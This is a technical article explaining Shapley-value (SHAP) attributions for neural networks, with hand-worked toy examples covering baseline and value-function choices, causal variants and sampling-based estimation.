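# Limits of Shapley-based explanations of neural networks

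## What a Shapley explanation of a neural network is

A Shapley-based explanation divides a machine-learning model's output for one input among the parts of that input. Suppose a network gives a loan applicant a score 8 points above its score for a reference applicant. The explanation might credit 3 of those points to income, 3 to savings and 2 to length of employment. These numbers are called attributions, and they add up to the 8 points.

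The dividing rule comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of what groups of players can earn together. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) made it the core of SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a framework for explaining predictions that they also released as software. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) reports over 29,000 Google Scholar citations for their paper. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls Shapley values the de facto standard for tabular data, which is data in rows and columns.

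### What a feedforward network computes

A feedforward neural network turns a list of numbers into an output through a fixed sequence of steps called layers. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) write the network as a chain of functions, each applied to the previous one's result. A small network can be built from two kinds of layer. One multiplies its inputs by weights, sums them and adds a constant, the bias. The other, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces negative numbers with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. Without a nonlinear step like this, any number of layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum plus a constant.

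An input feature is one part of the network's input, such as a table column, a region of an image or a word. A hidden unit is a number the network computes between input and output, and it changes with each input. A parameter is a weight or bias set during training, and it stays the same for every input.

Three networks small enough to work out by hand show the difference. Each takes three features, and each feature is either 0 or 1.

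$$A(x)=6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3)$$

$$B(x)=6-6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3)$$

$$C(x)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3)$$

Network A has two hidden units, and its output weights are 6 and 2. For the input (1,1,1), the hidden units are ReLU(1+1−1) = 1 and ReLU(1) = 1, so the output is 6 + 2 = 8. For (1,0,1), the first unit, which depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$, drops to 0, and the output drops to 2. The parameters, including the first unit's bias of −1, are the same in both calculations. Networks B and C also output 8 for (1,1,1), and this is the output to explain.

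### Present and absent features

Measuring a feature's contribution requires comparing the network's output with and without that feature. A coalition is a set of features treated as present while the others are treated as absent. An ordinary network cannot run on an input with missing values, so computing the explanation requires a rule for filling them in. This rule defines the value function $v(S)$, which gives the network's output when only the features in the coalition $S$ are present.

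In the simplest version, a single reference input, the baseline, supplies the values of the absent features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the result the single-reference value and write it as

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S}),$$

where $f$ is the network, $x_S$ holds the input's own values for the features in $S$, and $x'_{\bar S}$ holds the baseline's values for the rest. Other rules average over many reference inputs, and the choice can change the attributions.

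Take (0,0,0) as the baseline. The coalition $\{1,3\}$ then stands for the input (1,0,1), and three features give $2^3=8$ coalitions in all.

| Present features | Input to the network | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1,0,0) | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | (0,1,0) | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | (0,0,1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | (1,1,0) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 3 | (1,0,1) | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 2, 3 | (0,1,1) | 2 | 8 | 5 |
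| 1, 2, 3 | (1,1,1) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

### The Shapley formula

In an example from Shapley (1967), *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, the players are traders who own single gloves, and a matched pair sells for a dollar. Suppose two traders own a right glove each and a third owns the only left glove. They arrive in random order, and each receives whatever their arrival adds to the group's earnings. The left-glove owner completes a pair unless they arrive first, so they collect the dollar in four of the six possible orderings. A right-glove owner collects it only by arriving second, just after the left-glove owner, which happens in one of the six. The average payments are therefore 2/3 of a dollar for the owner of the scarce left glove and 1/6 for each right-glove owner.

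For a network, the features take the place of the traders and $v$ takes the place of the earnings. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ is the change in output on adding it, $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these changes over every coalition that lacks the feature:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

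Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering, since there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, out of $n!$ orderings. The formula therefore gives the same average as the glove calculation.

With three features the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. For $x_1$ in network A the marginal contributions are 0 to the empty coalition, 6 to $\{2\}$, 0 to $\{3\}$ and 6 to $\{2,3\}$. The Shapley value is 6/6 + 6/3 = 3. Going through the orderings one at a time gives the same number:

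| Order of adding features | $x_1$ adds in A | $x_1$ adds in B | $x_1$ adds in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ changes nothing in any of the three networks, so $x_2$ also gets 3. Feature $x_3$ adds 2 wherever it comes in the order. All three networks therefore have the Shapley values 3, 3 and 2.

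### The axioms and the uniqueness result

Averaging over orderings is one of many ways to divide 8 points. The usual argument for it is that no other way meets four conditions at once.

- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the output for the input minus the output for the baseline. In the example, 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 − 0.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get equal values, as $x_1$ and $x_2$ do.
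- Null player (or dummy): a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets 0. A fourth column that network A multiplied by zero would be such a feature.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each feature's value is the sum of its values under those two. One can explain the two terms of network A separately, getting (3, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 2), and add the results.

Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof of uniqueness, which network A illustrates. The proof uses "unanimity games". The unanimity game for a group $T$ assigns 1 to any coalition that contains every member of $T$ and 0 to all other coalitions. Network A's value function is 6 times the unanimity game for $\{1,2\}$ plus 2 times the one for $\{3\}$. In the 6-point part, $x_3$ is a null player and gets nothing, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they get 3 each. In the 2-point part,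 $x_1$ and $x_2$ are null players, so $x_3$ gets all 2 points. By additivity, the Shapley values must be 3, 3 and 2. The argument extends to any number of features because every value function with $v(\varnothing)=0$ is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. If a network's baseline output is not zero, one subtracts it first.

Authors count the axioms differently. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry attributes three to the 1953 paper, because Shapley's opening condition covers both efficiency and null players. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the full total is divided and lists symmetry, null player and additivity. It notes that for any two of these, other ways of dividing the total satisfy both but fail the third. The Shapley value is therefore unique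 only if one accepts every condition, and additivity is the hardest to defend as a matter of fairness.

Young's *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* replaces both additivity and the null-player condition with monotonicity. If a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's value must be at least as large too. The Shapley value is again the only value that satisfies this condition together with symmetry and efficiency. SHAP relies on this version of the axioms.

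### What Lundberg and Lee added

Statisticians had applied Shapley values to models long before SHAP. Kumar and colleagues cite work from 1987 and 2001 that used them to divide up the share of variance explained by a linear regression. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko had also used them before SHAP to explain single predictions of arbitrary classifiers, sampling coalitions at random to avoid evaluating every one.

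Lundberg and Lee started from the observation that several explanation methods, with quite different origins, produce an explanation of the same form:

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i z_i$$

Each $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\phi_0$ is the output with no features present. The explanation is itself a simple model that adds one term per feature to $\phi_0$. "A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" fits six existing methods into this form. Three were already based on Shapley values. The others were LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit for the output backwards through the layers.

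They then required three properties. Local accuracy, which is the same as efficiency, requires the terms to sum to the network's output. Missingness requires any feature absent from the input to receive zero. Consistency, which is Young's monotonicity applied to models, requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition. They proved that only the Shapley values have all three properties, which implied that the rival methods, as then used, violated local accuracy or consistency. They also proposed faster ways to estimate the values, including Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, and Deep SHAP, which uses the layers of a neural network.

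Lundberg and Lee's theorem is wrong as stated, but easy to repair. They left symmetry off the list of conditions because they held that consistency implies it. Van Batenburg, in a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gave a counterexample that uses one fixed ordering of the features for every model and credits each feature with what it adds in that ordering. On network A, the ordering 1, 2, 3 gives credits of 0, 6 and 2. They sum to 8, and consistency also holds because each credit is a single marginal contribution. But $x_1$ and $x_2$ get different credits, 0 and 6, even though they have identical roles in the network. Van Batenburg proved the full theorem after restoring symmetry and limiting the conditions to features present in the input.

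None of this changes the SHAP values, but a user who relies on the uniqueness result must now separately accept symmetry, the requirement that interchangeable features be treated equally. Not everyone accepts it. Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal by Christopher Frye and others to drop symmetry and count only orderings in which causes come before their effects.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether Shapley values match how people assign credit. In one task, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had only one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1, the average of adding 5 when it comes first and subtracting 3 when it comes second. In the other task, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together won as many dollars as their highest score. The Shapley split of the $5 is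 $3, $2 and $0. Answers from 30 people in the sickness task and 52 in the prize task agreed much better with SHAP than with the competing methods. This is modest support, and only for stories with simple rules. The participants also knew exactly how the output arose, unlike a person reading an explanation of a real network.

### Reading a SHAP chart

The explanation of a single prediction is usually drawn as a *waterfall plot*, a stack of horizontal bars. According to SHAP's documentation, the chart starts at the bottom from the model's average output over the background data, a sample of inputs that stands in for absent features. In each row, a red bar raises the running total or a blue bar lowers it, and the last bar ends at the model's output for this input. Grey text beside each feature's name gives its value. For network A, with the baseline (0,0,0) as the only background input, the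 chart would start at 0 and rise by 3, 3 and 2 to reach 8. Networks B and C would have the same chart.

By default, the chart has at most ten rows, and the software merges the smallest contributions into one of them, so it is easy to miss that a single bar can combine many minor features. The default units are also easy to miss and may be unfamiliar. In the documentation's example, a tree-based classifier predicts whether a person earned over $50,000 a year in the 1990s, and the bars are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". A bar of +1 does not correspond to a fixed change in percentage points. It raises the probability from 50% to 73% when the log-odds start at 0, but from about 95% to 98% when they start at 3.

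SHAP's bar chart comes in two versions that look alike. Given one row of values, SHAP draws a local chart, in which each bar shows a feature's attribution for that input. Given many rows, it draws a global chart, in which each bar shows the average absolute size of a feature's attribution. A feature that adds 3 for half the inputs and subtracts 3 for the other half gets a global bar of length 3. The global chart therefore doesn't show the direction of an effect or explain any particular person's result.

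### Three kinds of limit

A Shapley explanation can fail its user in three ways, and a remedy for one does little for the others.

Estimation error is the gap between a computed attribution and the exact Shapley value of the same value function. Eight coalitions are easy to evaluate, but the number doubles with every added feature and passes a billion at 30 features. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) assumes that a model of unknown structure requires estimation once it has more than a small number of features. In network A, a single random ordering gives $x_1$ a credit of 0 or 6 with equal probability, while the exact value is 3. Averaging over 100 random orderings leaves a typical error of 0.3, and 10,000 orderings reduce it to 0.03. More computation removes this error, and Boetius and colleagues have an algorithm for neural networks that computes guaranteed bounds on the exact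 value and tightens them as far as the available computation allows.

Exact Shapley values can still omit information. Networks A, B and C all have exact attributions of 3, 3 and 2, yet setting $x_1$ to 0 would lower the output by 6 in A, by nothing in B and by 3 in C. Each calculation reduces eight coalition values to three attributions, which do not show this difference. More sampling would not distinguish the networks, because it would only estimate the same three attributions. Showing the difference requires reporting more than one number per feature or computing a different quantity.

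The remaining difficulty is that readers can misinterpret an attribution even when it is exact and sufficient for the question at hand. They may mistake log-odds for percentages, or read a credit of 3 as a prediction of what would happen if the feature changed. Kumar and colleagues rightly separate such human-centred objections from their mathematical ones, since adding omitted information can make an explanation harder to understand. A chart of ten features has ten bars, and adding one for every pair of features would bring 45 more. Only a test with loan officers can show whether they decide better with 55 bars than with ten.

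## Deciding what it means for a feature to be absent

Every attribution computed so far for network A depends on the baseline (0,0,0). If the baseline is (1,0,0) instead, the input (1,1,1) has the same $x_1$ as the baseline, so treating $x_1$ as absent changes nothing, and its attribution falls from 3 to 0. Feature $x_2$ gets 6 and $x_3$ still gets 2. These are also exact Shapley values for the same network and input, and they also add up to 8. More computation cannot settle which set to report, because the two sets define "absent" differently.

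### Three value functions

The rule used so far, $v(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})$ with a single baseline $x'$, is the *fixed-baseline* value function. It explains why the network gave this output rather than the one for $x'$. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, favour this version, partly because the baseline can be chosen to suit the person asking. For a rejected loan applicant, they suggest a baseline that shares the applicant's age and other unchangeable features, so that only features the applicant can change receive credit. A fixed baseline can also mislead, because a feature that equals its baseline value gets zero credit however heavily the network relies on it.

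The *marginal* value function averages over many reference inputs:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $X$ is a random row of the background data, and the absent features take their values from that row regardless of the present features' values. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) points out that the resulting Shapley values are averages of fixed-baseline ones, with each background row used once as the baseline. If the background consists of (0,0,0) and (1,0,0), network A's attributions are therefore 1.5, 4.5 and 2. They account for the difference between the network's output and its average output over the background data.

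The *conditional* value function averages only over cases that share the present features' values:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

If age is present with a value of 80 and blood pressure is absent, the conditional version draws the blood pressure from other 80-year-olds, while the marginal version might draw it from a child. Conditional attributions measure how much learning a feature's value changes the expected output.

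The marginal and conditional versions agree when the features are independent of each other, but features in real tabular data seldom are. Sarpong and Commey give the example of credit scoring, where age, tenure and account balance are often highly correlated.

The label "SHAP" can refer to different value functions. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages, but their Kernel SHAP assumes independent features and approximates those averages with marginal ones. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for tree-based models, default to marginal values. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant in recent work, but *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls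 the conditional version standard. Papers also call marginal values "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional values "observational" or "on-manifold", where the manifold is the region of input space that real data occupy.

### A copied feature

The difference is easiest to see in a case from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. A model outputs its first input and ignores its second, so $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. In the data, $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, and both are 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half. For the input (1,1), the coalitions have these values:

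| Present features | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |

Under the marginal version, $x_1$ adds 1/2 whether it comes first or second, so it gets the whole 1/2 and $x_2$ gets 0. Under the conditional version, whichever feature comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, because the first feature's value already determines the second's. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 1/4, so half the credit goes to $x_2$, which the model never uses.

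The null-player axiom concerns the value function, and in the conditional column $x_2$ raises $v$ from 1/2 to 1, so this result does not violate the axiom, though it appears to. The uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has chosen $v$, so it does not determine which $v$ to choose.

The marginal version has its own weakness. To find $v(\{1\})$, it averages the outputs for (1,0) and (1,1), and (1,0) never occurs in the data. That does no harm with $f$, but consider a second model:

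$$h(x_1,x_2)=x_1+4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

On every real case $x_1-x_2$ is 0, so $h$ and $f$ give the same output. But at (1,0), an input the model will never receive, $h$ outputs 5. This alone changes the marginal attributions for (1,1) from 1/2 and 0 to 1.5 and −1. The conditional attributions stay at 1/4 each.

### The dilemma

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. Marginal values depend on how a network extrapolates beyond its training data. In their example, one column is the product of two others, $x_3=x_1x_2$. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are present and $x_3$ is absent, the calculation takes $x_3$ from another row, so it almost certainly does not equal $x_1x_2$. The network has learned little about such inputs, and its outputs for them may not reflect how it handles real ones.

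Conditional values avoid those inputs but require an estimate of how the features depend on each other, for up to $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ features. A trained network does not provide this estimate. The results also depend on which columns one counts as features. Suppose a model outputs 6 when two independent features $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise, and each feature is 1 half the time. For the input (1,1), the conditional attributions are 2.25 each. If we add a column $c$ that copies $b$, the attributions become 2.5 for $a$ and 1 each for $b$ and $c$. The attribution for $a$ changes even though $a$ is independent of $c$. Kumar and colleagues note that if $b$ were a sensitive feature and $c$ a column that perfectly tracks it, two fairness audits of the same function could report different results.

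### The case for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues think the marginal value function is the correct choice. They distinguish the real features of a person or object from the numbers fed into an algorithm. Changing a real feature may change others, but one can set the input $x_1$ to any value and leave the other inputs alone. The average output after doing so is exactly the marginal value function. Marginal values therefore describe what causes the algorithm's output, and on this view a better estimate of the conditional average would make SHAP worse.

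Their experiments are weaker than their argument. They used linear models and defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Marginal attributions came closer to this figure than conditional ones did, on both simulated data and smartphone motion data. But this figure is also the exact marginal Shapley value for a linear model, so using it as the benchmark makes the test circular.

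Sundararajan and Najmi add practical objections to the conditional version. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features, but conditional attributions also gave credit to the other seven. An auditor could wrongly conclude from this that a model uses a forbidden feature.

They also found that conditional averages are fragile when computed directly from a dataset. Suppose each of the input's values appears nowhere else in the data. Fixing any single feature then leaves only the input itself to average over, so the first feature in each ordering receives the entire attribution, and over all orderings every feature gets the same attribution. Adding a tiny amount of noise to continuous measurements is enough to cause this. Averaging over similar rows instead of identical ones helps, but the attributions then depend on the definition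 of "similar", which the method doesn't specify.

### The case for conditional values

The most direct evidence against using unrealistic inputs comes from *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020), which used 10,000 generated data points with 20 features each. In a normal point, all 20 features are noisy readings of the same hidden 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that are outliers, the first five features are noisy readings of the opposite value. A tree-based detector separated the outliers from the normal points perfectly.

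A good explanation of an outlier should give its five largest attributions to those five features. Marginal explanations failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional explanations failed far less often. The detector's outputs showed that combining values from two different points often creates an outlier, so the marginal calculation was partly explaining outliers that it had created.

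Frye and colleagues found a related problem in a neural network that recognises handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. When many pixels came from other images, the network's output carried little information, so the marginal attributions depended mainly on coalitions that contained most of the pixels. These attributions were spread faintly across the image, while the conditional ones followed the pen strokes. The dependence on large coalitions is a defect, although a clearer picture is not necessarily a more accurate explanation. Frye and colleagues also used a network trained on census data to show that a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can hide its dependence on a sensitive feature.

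Their remedy requires a second model, either a generative model that fills in absent features plausibly or a surrogate network that learns to predict the original model's output from partial inputs. On a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features, they could calculate the lowest achievable mean squared error, which was 0.0436. The surrogate reached 0.0441, the generative model 0.0536 and marginal sampling 0.0634. With images, nobody can calculate that minimum, so a user cannot tell how much the second model's errors have distorted the explanation.

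### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the marginal and conditional approaches answer different questions. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know about the bank's model. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on peer-to-peer loans, ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional attribution, and then set up to ten of them, in order, to their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because the conditional one included features that had little or no effect on the model.

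A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares less about any particular model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a sparse linear model. Such a model tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional attributions spread credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes.

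Spreading credit among correlated features can also reveal that a model uses proxies for a feature it was not given. When Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index (BMI), BMI still received credit under conditional Shapley values because it was correlated with features the model did use. Sundararajan and Najmi would count this as an error, but an auditor who suspects indirect discrimination may want this information.

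Marginal or fixed-baseline values are the better default for explaining a network's own output, and Chen and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. That conclusion holds only if the network behaves sensibly on the mixed inputs these methods create. Their experiments could not test this condition because they used linear models, which cannot behave erratically away from the data as a neural network can.

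### Causal variants

Neither version takes account of which features cause which in the world. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, replace "given that the feature has this value" with "if someone set the feature to this value", which they write with the *do* operator from causal inference:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

In this version, the absent features respond as they would in the world. For example, setting the season changes the temperature, but not the reverse. Janzing and colleagues use the same notation for changes to the algorithm's input, where no other feature responds, so "interventional" can refer to either version.

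Heskes and colleagues illustrate the idea with bike rentals. Suppose a model ignores the season and predicts 10 extra rentals for every degree above the yearly average of 10 °C. On a 13 °C day it predicts 30 more rentals than average, and marginal values attribute all 30 to temperature at any time of year. If the day is in winter and the winter average is 4 °C, the causal values are −30 for season and +60 for temperature, because the day is much warmer than the winter average. If it is in autumn and the autumn average is 14 °C, they are +20 for season and +10 for temperature. The earlier proposal, which counts only orderings in which causes come before effects, would give the winter day the full −60 for season and +90 for temperature.

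Conditional values happen to match the causal ones here, but the two differ when the model uses only the cause. If a hotel's model predicts occupancy from the season alone, conditional values still give credit to temperature because it indicates the season, while causal values give it none.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives another example. A doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for signs of diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In the paper's simulation, glucose equals 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 125 suggests diabetes in someone who ate nothing, but 100 units of carbohydrate would fully explain it. A large breakfast therefore lowers the estimated probability of diabetes, and its conditional Shapley value is negative, which a reader could mistake for a health benefit. Martin and Haufe's alternative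 applies the *do* operator to the other features and gives breakfast a value of zero. Zero is the right answer to a question about the disease but would be wrong for one about the predictor, which uses breakfast to interpret the glucose reading.

All these variants need a causal diagram or at least a partial causal order, which data alone generally cannot provide. Kumar and colleagues see the results' sensitivity to this prior knowledge as a significant limitation.

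### Images and text

Removing part of an image means replacing it with something else. The simplest choice is black, but this can distort the explanation. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels as "dog". The explanation of a real dog photograph will then partly reflect the classifier's response to black pixels. A black baseline also gives zero credit to anything already black, such as the dog's coat, and a grey baseline does the same for grey objects.

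Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero baseline almost always wrong for images and recommend a blurred or average image. But blurring preserves colour and rough shape, so a network that recognises grass by its green may respond to a blurred lawn much as it does to a sharp one, and the lawn will then get too little credit. For neural networks more generally, *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) argues for a neutral baseline instead of zero.

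To make a word absent from a text, one can delete it or replace it with a placeholder called a mask. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, so the change in output reflects the word's meaning. Deleting "film" leaves a broken sentence, and the change in output may reflect the network's response to bad grammar. Deletion also shifts every later word to a new position. A mask keeps the positions, but a network trained without that mask won't necessarily treat it as missing information. Sarpong and Commey also warn against comparing attributions for whole words with attributions for the word fragments that many language models take as input.

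### Choosing, reporting and checking

The choice should start from the comparison the reader cares about. An applicant who asks why the bank refused them and accepted others needs a background of accepted applicants. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested eight value functions with fraud analysts, including one that selects background rows by the model's output in this way. A developer who wants to know what the network does with its inputs needs marginal or fixed-baseline values. Conditional values suit questions about what a measurement reveals, and causal values suit questions about what would follow from a change in the world, if someone can defend the causal diagram. When features are closely related, it is worth computing both marginal and conditional values, because the gap between them shows how much of the credit comes from those relationships.

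Anyone who publishes Shapley attributions should state the value function, the baseline or the source and number of background rows, and what counts as one feature. "Marginal" alone is ambiguous, because some methods draw all absent features from the same row and others draw each one separately. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the difference with the product $x_1x_2$ on data where (0,0) and (1,1) are equally common. The average output is 1/2 over real rows but 1/4 over separately drawn values, so the attributions for (1,1) add up to different totals. Sarpong and Commey also recommend reporting the known weaknesses of the chosen setting. Their sample entry for a credit model lists 1,000 reference rows and a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio.

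The report must also name the output being explained. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) compared explanations of one model's log-odds, probability and final yes-or-no decision. The signs of the attributions, and even which feature was most important, could differ between these outputs. For an applicant who is exactly average on two independent features, both attributions are zero in log-odds. If the average applicant falls on the "yes" side of the cut-off, both attributions are positive for the decision, because learning that a feature is average rules out the extreme values that would have led to "no".

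A quick check is to recompute the attributions under a second, equally defensible baseline and compare the rankings. For network A, $x_1$ ties with $x_2$ for first under the baseline (0,0,0) but ranks last under (1,0,0). Any claim that $x_1$ is important should therefore include the baseline used. If the background sample is small, a change in ranking may be partly due to sampling noise.

A feature ranking that stays the same across baselines is only mildly reassuring, since two baselines can produce the same kind of unrealistic input. Frye and colleagues looked for that problem directly with an outlier detector. Another direct check is to plot the network's outputs on the mixed inputs beside its outputs on real ones. If the two distributions barely overlap, the marginal attributions depend largely on behaviour that the network never shows in use.

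## Estimating the values and measuring the error

The value function determines each attribution exactly, and the direct way to compute the attributions is to evaluate every coalition. A network with 20 features has $2^{20}$ coalitions, about a million, and with 100 background rows each coalition takes 100 runs of the network. Explaining one output therefore takes about $10^8$ runs, or 29 hours at a millisecond per run.

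Small networks take far less time because a graphics processor can handle many inputs at once. Boetius and colleagues took nine seconds to enumerate every coalition for a credit model with 20 features and eight hidden units. Enumeration ran out of memory for a network of the same size with 22 features.

### What the hardness result rules out

Computing exact Shapley values for neural networks is #P-hard in general. The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions, and computer scientists believe the hardest of these are harder than NP-complete problems, which require only deciding whether a solution exists. Researchers therefore don't expect to find an exact method that is fast for every network.

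Shapley values can still be easy to compute for particular networks. In a linear model, a marginal Shapley value is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, which takes one multiplication however many features there are. The result also doesn't rule out sampling coalitions until the typical error is below 0.1, or any other chosen size, though this may take a great many samples.

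### Sampling random orderings

Permutation sampling replaces the average over all orderings with an average over some of them. It starts with every feature absent, adds the features one at a time in a random order, and credits each with the change in output. It repeats this with new orderings. Each ordering of $n$ features takes $n+1$ evaluations of the value function and yields one estimate of each feature's value.

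In network A, $x_1$ receives a credit of 6 when it comes after $x_2$ and 0 when it comes before, so the credit from any one ordering is 3 away from the exact value of 3. The average over $m$ independent orderings has a standard error, or typical distance from the exact value, of $3/\sqrt{m}$. Reducing this to 0.1 takes $(3/0.1)^2=900$ orderings, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 3,600.

In network C, $x_1$ adds 3 in every ordering, so a single ordering gives the exact answer. The number of orderings needed for a good estimate therefore depends on how much a feature's contribution varies with the features already present. This variation can't be determined from the Shapley values, which are the same in both networks. Sampling is also unnecessary for network A, because it has only eight coalitions to evaluate, while 900 orderings take 3,600 evaluations.

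A simple improvement is to follow each ordering with its reverse. In network A, $x_1$ comes after $x_2$ in exactly one of the two, so every pair averages 3 and the noise disappears. The figure of 900 holds only for independent orderings.

Pairing each ordering with its reverse helps less when three features act together. The function $6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ outputs 6 only if all three features are 1, and each feature has an exact Shapley value of 2. In a single ordering, a feature receives 6 if it comes last and 0 otherwise. Its average over an ordering and the reverse is 3 if it is at either end and 0 if it is in the middle. The standard deviation of that average is 1.4, compared with 2 for two independent orderings.

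The background data are a separate source of error. If half the population looks like (0,0,0) and half like (1,0,0), network A's marginal attribution for $x_1$ is 1.5, the average of 3 and 0. A random background of 100 rows will rarely contain 50 of each, so even an attribution computed exactly from those rows will typically miss 1.5 by 0.15. Only using more background rows reduces this error; sampling more orderings does not.

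### Fitting a linear function to the coalitions

KernelSHAP treats the problem as a regression. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, start from the fact that the Shapley values are the coefficients of the best linear approximation to the value function, for a particular meaning of "best". After subtracting $v(\varnothing)$ from every value, one minimises

$$\sum_{S}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{1}{\binom{n-2}{|S|-1}},$$

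over all coalitions except the empty and the full one, while requiring the coefficients to add up to $v(N)$. The weights $\mu(S)$ favour very small and very large coalitions. With 20 features, a coalition of one has 48,620 times the weight of a coalition of ten.

With three features, all the weights equal 1. For network A, the attributions 3, 3 and 2 predict 3 for the coalition $\{1\}$, whose value is 0, and 5 for $\{1,3\}$, whose value is 2. They are off by 3 on four of the six coalitions, for a total squared error of 36. No other attributions that add up to 8 give a smaller total.

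KernelSHAP saves time by fitting this regression to a random sample of coalitions, so its error depends on which coalitions are sampled. Suppose the sample contains only $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$, which both have value 0 in network A. The best fit gives 0 to both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the constraint then gives all 8 points to $x_3$. This fits the sampled coalitions perfectly and adds up to the right total, but all three attributions are wrong. As the sample grows to include every coalition, the estimates approach the exact values.

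*Paired sampling* also helps here. It evaluates each coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the features it leaves out. In the Shapley formula for any feature, a coalition and its complement have equal weights with opposite signs, so only the difference between their values matters. In network A, the pairs $\{1\},\{2,3\}$ and $\{2\},\{1,3\}$ are enough for the regression to return exactly 3, 3 and 2.

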